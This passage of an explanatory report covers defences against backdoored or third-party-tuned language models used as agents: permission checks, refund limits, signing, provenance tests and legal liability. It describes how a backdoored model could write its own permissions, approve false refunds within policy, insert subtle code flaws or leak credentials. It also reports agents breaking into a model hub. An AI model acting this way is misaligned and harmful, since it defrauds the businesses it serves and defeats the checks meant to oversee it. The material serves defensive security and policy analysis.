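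The division is more useful the other way round, with a trusted model as the planner and the third-party-tuned model as the reader. The shop could use a model tuned for Kashmiri to extract order numbers from Kashmiri complaints. A backdoor in that model could produce false order numbers but couldn't call a tool. This works less well for programming, because a coding agent often has to read a file before it can tell what to do next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that this kind of design can't handle tasks whose steps are specified in the untrusted material.

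Permission checks on individual actions carry over best to untrusted models, because they don't depend on why the model proposed an action. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) deliberately assumes nothing about the model's reasoning. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots, doesn't let the model influence its own permissions, even if the operator hosts and fine-tunes the model.

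*Bounded Agents* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It simulated a completely compromised model by inserting the attacker's tool calls directly into the agent's loop, where permission checks examined them. Eighteen attacks across four kinds of work still succeeded, four of them because no rule prohibited the pair of actions they used. Such checks work only as well as their rules, and an agent with many tools needs many rules.

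Before relying on one of these systems, a buyer should find out who writes its rules. In its tests, *Progent* (2025) used GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the rules for each task. A backdoored model doing both jobs could presumably grant itself the permission its payload needed, so a person or a different model should write the rules. The buyer should also check what the designers assumed about the model. *Agentao* (2026), for example, treats it as unreliable but not malicious. Its checks might well stop a backdoored model too, but its designers don't claim that they would.

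### When a permitted action is the wrong one

All these measures leave the agent able to do its job, so it can still do that job badly on purpose. *AgentCap* (2026), another system of permission checks, guarantees that an action goes ahead only if the policy allows it, but acknowledges that this can't make up for a policy that allows too much.

Even a careful policy can't verify every claim. The refund procedure can reject any amount over $100, but it can't check whether a parcel went missing. If the shop allows 50 refunds a day, a model that approved false claims could cost it up to $5,000 a day without breaking a rule. The records would look normal, with a real order number, a permitted amount and a sensible reason for each refund.

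The shop can catch some of these by comparing refunds with the courier's delivery records, which the agent can't change. Where no independent record exists, the shop can only limit the total amount refunded. If staff audit refunds once a week, the shop could lose up to $35,000 between audits under the daily limit, and it can lower the limit if that is too much.

An untrusted model is harder to contain in programming. A coding agent must be able to edit code, and no permission rule can distinguish a correct security check from one with a subtle flaw. Tests help if somebody else wrote them and the agent can't edit them. But they will miss a flaw nobody thought to test for, so a person has to review the parts of the program that handle passwords, payments and input from strangers.

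### Alternatives to giving the model tools

If the developer decides that these controls are too much work for one coding assistant, she could use the same model without tools, tune the original release herself, or pay for a hosted model.

| Option | Whom she has to trust | What remains possible | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party model, text only | Everyone who altered the model | Flawed code or bad advice that she acts on | She runs and tests everything herself |
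| Original release, tuned in-house | Its developer and the sources of her examples | A backdoor in the original; safety lost in tuning | Collecting examples and testing the result |
| Hosted model | The supplier | Mistakes, injected instructions and hidden behaviour | Her employer's code leaves the laptop |

Restricting an untrusted model to text removes the most danger for the least effort. When Haryati and Zychlinski gave their model no shell, it made no tool calls and answered the question. The model could still suggest a harmful command, as the trojan-carrying models on Hugging Face did, but it would do damage only if the developer ran it. She would lose very little if she used the model for translation, summaries or questions about code, but a coding agent would be much less useful because she would have to run the tests and paste the errors back herself.

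Tuning the original release in-house removes the need to trust an anonymous uploader, and it takes less computing power than many people would expect. Haryati and Zychlinski trained their malicious adapter in about three hours on one Apple computer, and a benign adapter of similar size should take about as long. Good training examples are harder to get. If a developer generates them with another model, the tuned model may pick up that model's faults, and even benign examples can weaken the original's safeguards. The developer would therefore still need to test the tuned model and apply the same limits if she gave it tools.

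A hosted model may offer better protection against injected instructions. Matsuoka cites September 2025 tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, in which agents running DeepSeek's open-weight R1-0528 tried to send credentials to an attacker in 37 per cent of the relevant cases. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss did so in 27 per cent, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 did so in an average of 4 per cent. Newer models have since replaced most of these. The tests measured how easily text could mislead a model and did not check for planted backdoors.

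A hosted model also needs limits on its tools, because commercial models make destructive mistakes too, as PocketOS discovered.

Since her employer's code must stay on the laptop, the developer's best option is probably to run the original release in a sandbox, with invented test data and no password. If the uploader's version writes better code, she can ask it for suggestions in a window with no tools and read them before she runs anything.

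## Provenance records, standards and legal duties

If the developer decides to run the original release, she first has to verify that the file she downloads is the original, which she can do with a signature. It is much harder to learn what went into a modified model, or to find somebody who will pay for the damage it does.

### What a signature proves

To sign a model, the publisher computes a hash of each file and puts the hashes in a list, called a manifest. A signing program then uses the publisher's private key to produce a signature $\sigma$ for the manifest $M$. The user checks the signature and the files. If $pk$ is the publisher's public key, $h_i$ the hash listed for file $i$, and $f_i$ the file she downloaded, she needs

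$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk, M, \sigma)=\text{true} \quad\text{and}\quad H(f_i)=h_i \ \text{for every } i.$$

The signature check fails if anyone has changed the manifest or signed it with a different key, and the hash check fails if anyone has changed even one bit of a file.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). One signature covers the weights, configuration and vocabulary together, so an attacker can't replace one file without invalidating the signature. The format accepts many kinds of key, including one that the publisher has just created under an invented name. With Sigstore, an open-source signing service, the publisher can instead log in with an existing account and receive a short-lived certificate tied to it. Sigstore records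 each signing in a public log.

The developer therefore has to check who signed the model as well as whether the signature is valid. The people behind the false Privacy Filter could have signed it correctly from their own account, and the signature would have helped only users who noticed that the account wasn't OpenAI's. Mir2k could have signed the clean templates and, four days later, the malicious ones. A signature protects best against changes made by someone other than the publisher, such as an intruder who alters a file on the hub, and doesn't show what the publisher trained into the weights.

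Few hubs seem to sign models routinely. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. One example is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, which users verify with NVIDIA's certificate. A valid signature therefore shows that NVIDIA released that copy, not that Meta did.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a trial with Kaggle, Google's model hub, in which the hub signed each model automatically when its author uploaded it. Publishers have to do almost nothing under this arrangement, but users must also trust the hub. The case study overstates the protection by presenting signing as a way to secure models, since a signed model can still contain a backdoor. It also calls the Kaggle work an integration in one place and a prototype in another. The signing software was still labelled "alpha" in its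 October 2025 release, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025).

### Quantised builds that nobody can check

The original developer's signature on a model's weights doesn't cover the quantised builds that most people run on laptops. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories to see whether an outsider could repeat the conversion and get an identical file. The source weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 of them, but none of the 198 recorded the full software environment used for the conversion.

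The environment matters because processors round differently. Suppose a program that works to two decimal places multiplies 0.15 by 0.15 and adds 0.003. If it rounds only at the end, 0.0255 becomes 0.03. If it also rounds after multiplying, it gets 0.02 plus 0.003, which rounds to 0.02. Differences like this change the step size the converter chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the numbers it stores.

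Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories with unusually good records. Using only the model cards, they reproduced one. After they worked out two missing details, a compiler setting and the precision used for each table of weights, they reproduced seven on ordinary PC processors. The publisher also has to supply the calibration file, because when Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, 141 of the model's 335 tables changed.

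The zero is therefore due to missing records, not a technical barrier. A converter could publish the missing details in a short file, and the developer could then check the build without having to trust the converter. But a successful check would show only that the converter made the build from the source weights as described. Any backdoor in those weights would also be in the build.

An approximate match is much weaker evidence than an exact one. In Liu and Tsai's tests, an attacker could change up to about 0.2 per cent of the weights by one step each, and the changes could not be told apart from ordinary rounding differences.

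### What component lists contain

A component list is a machine-readable record of what went into a piece of software. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. Such a list helps most when somebody finds a fault in a base model and users need to know which other models inherited it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable and found that 136 of them had a total of 419 recorded fine-tuned descendants. That count would miss any descendant whose publisher didn't name its parent.

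Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an OWASP tool to generate bills of materials in CycloneDX format for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. Of these, 73 per cent named a licence, but only 39 per cent named a dataset and only 10 per cent included any assessment of safety risks. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

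The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, but this overstates how much the publishers documented. The tool gives 20 points for basic fields that every list contained, and no model scored below 46.6. However, the tool may also have missed some information. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although many model cards have a section on intended use. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction method may affect the results.

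Less popular models probably have worse records. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier survey of 159,000 Hugging Face models, which found that 14 per cent disclosed their training datasets and 32 per cent a licence. The two studies chose their models differently, so the higher recent figures don't show that publishers now disclose more.

A complete list still depends on the publisher's honesty. Erfan and colleagues describe a system, AIBoMGen, that produces a signed list while the model is training. This list would be harder to falsify, but users would have to trust whoever ran the training platform. Lists are also of little help in explaining an incident. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* that lists describe an agent's parts but not how it came to take a particular action.

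### Testing a model's ancestry

A user who doubts the model card can test which base model a file came from. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, do this using only the models' answers. They give a possible parent $f$ and the suspect model $g$ the same $T$ random prompts and measure how often both produce the same next token:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_j)=g(x_j)\big].$$

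Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the test also measures how often the suspect model agrees with a set of control models. Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and with the most similar control on 450. The gap is nearly eight standard errors, far too large to be chance.

The researchers tried the test on over 600 Hugging Face models with up to four billion parameters. Between 90 and 95 per cent of its positive results were correct, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models. Heavy tuning can hide a derived model's resemblance to its base model. Neither this study nor *Stemma* (2026), which presents a similar test, considers publishers who deliberately disguise a model's origin.

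The developer has the weights, so she can test more directly whether the model descends from another. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) compute a score by comparing the patterns that training leaves in models' weights, after removing a pattern that unrelated models also share. On their benchmarks, the score completely separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantised descendants from unrelated models. It also excluded distilled models, which learn to imitate another model's output without inheriting its weights. In a small trial, it correctly classified all ten public models tested as relatives or non-relatives of LLaMA-2.

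Base developers can also test whether a suspect model was built from theirs. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a method that works because later training examples leave stronger traces than earlier ones. Anyone who knows the order of the original training data can look for those traces in the suspect model's answers.

The developer could use an ancestry test to find out which original to compare her model with, and that comparison exposes some kinds of tampering. The test can't show what the tuner changed or why.

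| Record or test | What it can establish | What remains unknown | Availability for community models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Who released the files, and that they are unchanged | Whether the release was safe | Kaggle has tried signing uploads; NVIDIA signs its own models |
| Repeatable conversion | That a quantised build came from a particular model | Whether that model was safe | None of 198 popular repositories recorded every setting |
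| Component list | What the publisher claims went into the model | Whether the claims are true or complete | 39% of generated lists named a dataset |
| Ancestry test | Which model it descends from | What the tuner changed | Users can run some tests themselves |

### How the main security lists classify the risk

OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications has separate entries for how a bad model enters a system and for the harm it can do afterwards. The supply-chain entry, LLM03, covers tampered models, malicious adapters and weak provenance. The entry on excessive agency, LLM06, covers systems with more tools, permissions or independence than their work requires. OWASP's later list for agents has a supply-chain entry, ASI04, that also covers tools and other components an agent loads while running.

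A model tuned by a third party and given a database password belongs under all of these entries. A company that assigns the entries to different teams could miss the connection between them. One team might approve the model because it has no permissions yet, and another might approve the permissions because the model has already passed review.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for public comments on securing agents against risks that included backdoor attacks. In February, it announced an initiative on standards for agents. Neither step created a certificate that the developer could look for on a model card.

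### When a tuner becomes a provider under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. The provider is normally whoever developed the model and released it under their own name. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act itself doesn't settle who must comply after somebody else fine-tunes the model.

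The European Commission has issued guidelines to fill this gap. According to its *General FAQ*, a person who modifies a model becomes a provider only when the modification uses more than one-third of the computing used to train the original. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, describes the one-third figure as a presumption, with the Commission judging each case individually.

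Almost no fine-tune on a hub comes near the threshold. A common estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. Suppose the uploader started with a nine-billion-parameter model that its developer had trained on 15 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on 20 million. The original training took about $8.1\times10^{23}$ operations and the fine-tune about $1.1\times10^{18}$. The fine-tune would need to be 250,000 times as large to reach the threshold.

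Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that tuners who can't find or estimate the original figure use a fixed one instead. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* puts this fixed figure at a third of $10^{23}$ operations for most models, which is still about 30,000 times as many as the uploader's fine-tune used.

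The threshold spares hobbyists paperwork, but it has little to do with how dangerous a hidden behaviour is. Researchers have planted backdoors with a few minutes or hours of work on one machine, and abliteration needs no training. If the uploader did become a provider, the duties would cover only the modification, including the changes made and the new training data, which is the information the developer lacks.

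The original developer keeps its duties when somebody else modifies the model. Developers of free and open-source models may be exempt from some of the documentation rules, unless the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to continue.

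The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as employment. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for most of these rules. They would apply to a company that used a modified model to rank job applicants, but probably not to an online shop that used one to handle refunds.

### Product security and defective software

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers software that companies supply commercially. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and their main security duties begin on 11 December 2027. They must take care over third-party components, including free software.

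The regulation doesn't cover free software that nobody supplies commercially, and it places lighter duties on organisations that support free software intended for commercial use. According to its recitals, hosting software in an open repository doesn't by itself count as putting it on the market. An unpaid tuner and a hub would therefore mostly avoid these duties, while a company that sold an agent containing the tuner's model would have to vet the model. It is less clear whether a file of weights counts as software on its own.

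The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for harm from a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. This could help someone harmed by a backdoor that no expert can locate.

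The directive also exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product remains liable for the software's defects. Only individuals can claim, and they can claim for corrupted data only if they did not use it for professional purposes. A customer who lost family photographs might therefore have a claim, while a shop that had to rebuild its orders table would have to rely on a contract or on ordinary national law.

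### The American debate over open weights

The American debate has mostly been about whether developers should be free to publish powerful weights at all. In 2024 a US Commerce Department agency advised the government to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them, and the administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged their release. By August 2026, however, the United States was considering a ban, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*. The article also describes how GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, helped contain the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face.

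Supporters of restrictions on open weights can point out that nobody can recall weights after publication and that anyone can remove a model's safeguards. Opponents can reply that open weights let companies keep data on their own machines and let outsiders study how models fail.

A ban on future releases would do little to reduce the risk the developer faces, because people already have copies of the seven- and nine-billion-parameter models that researchers have used to demonstrate backdoors. A ban aimed at Chinese models would also miss anyone outside China who tuned an American model.

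### Who answers for corrupted records

Suppose an online shop in the EU downloads a model fine-tuned by an anonymous developer and lets it update the orders table. The model changes the delivery addresses on 2,000 orders, and the parcels go to strangers.

Customers will turn to the shop, because it took their money and promised delivery. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the accidental or unlawful alteration of personal data can be a data breach. The shop normally has 72 hours to report a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Customers can seek compensation unless the shop proves it was not responsible. That would be difficult if the shop chose the model and gave it more access than it needed.

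The tuner is the most culpable party if the change was deliberate, since damaging other people's data is a crime in most countries. But the police and courts can do little if they have only the tuner's nickname. If careless training caused the fault, the shop would also have to overcome the disclaimer in a typical free licence.

The original developer is an unlikely defendant because somebody else altered the model. The shop would need evidence that the fault existed before that change. It could run the original model on the same inputs, but if that model behaved correctly, the result would help the developer's defence.

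The EU's Digital Services Act gives a model hub some protection, since it generally shields hosts from liability for illegal material until they know about it. Once they know, they must act quickly to keep that protection. A hub that left a model online after a credible report about it would be in a much weaker position than one that had never been warned.

If the shop had bought a finished agent from a software company, even one built on the same open model, it would at least have a contract and a named business to pursue.

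Any claim depends on what the shop recorded. Nian and colleagues list what an investigator must establish: what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the records are trustworthy. They prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant log entry, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent broke that rule, however many events were logged. A shop that never recorded its model's hash might be unable to show whose file it was running.

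Even a complete log may not show why the model produced the harmful update, so the shop should also keep the model file and the full context of the run so that an expert can repeat it. If the tuned model produced the same update again and the original model did not, the tuning would be the likely cause, though this would not show that the tuner intended it.

In practice, the shop will probably bear most of the cost. This is partly fair, because only the shop could have restricted the agent to a safer procedure. But it also means an anonymous tuner can cause serious damage and pay nothing.

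### Whether hubs and tuners should have stricter duties

A few hubs handle most of the sharing, so a rule for them could cover millions of models. The hubs could verify publishers' identities privately, which would give victims somebody to pursue and make it harder for one criminal to open many accounts. They could also sign every upload and require publishers to provide the hash of the base model. Tuners know which examples they used and could record them with little effort.

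How much work a legal duty would create for model hubs would depend on what the law required. Erfan and colleagues counted 1,145,805 models created on Hugging Face in 2025, or about 3,100 a day. If a hub had to scan all of them for backdoors and the scan wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean models, staff would have about 31 false alarms to review each day. The hub still could not certify that the models that passed were free of backdoors.

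Liability could also deter honest publishers more than criminals. A student who published a model for a rare language might withdraw it rather than risk a lawsuit, while a criminal would use a stolen identity. Researchers who publish backdoored models so that others can study them would need an exemption. Some uploaders would move to hubs in other countries or share files directly, without any scanning.

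These objections are strong against a duty to guarantee that a model is safe, which no one can meet, but weaker against a duty to keep records. Publishing the base model's hash, the conversion settings and a description of the training data would take an honest tuner minutes if tuning software collected most of it automatically. This duty would not stop a determined liar, but a false record would give investigators a specific claim to disprove.

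Lawmakers could exempt most hobbyists by applying the duty only to models above a download threshold. Of the 2.9 million models in Erfan and colleagues' snapshot, only 3.3 per cent had more than 100 downloads. The hub would have to act as soon as a model passed the threshold, because a fake can reach the top of the trending list within a day.
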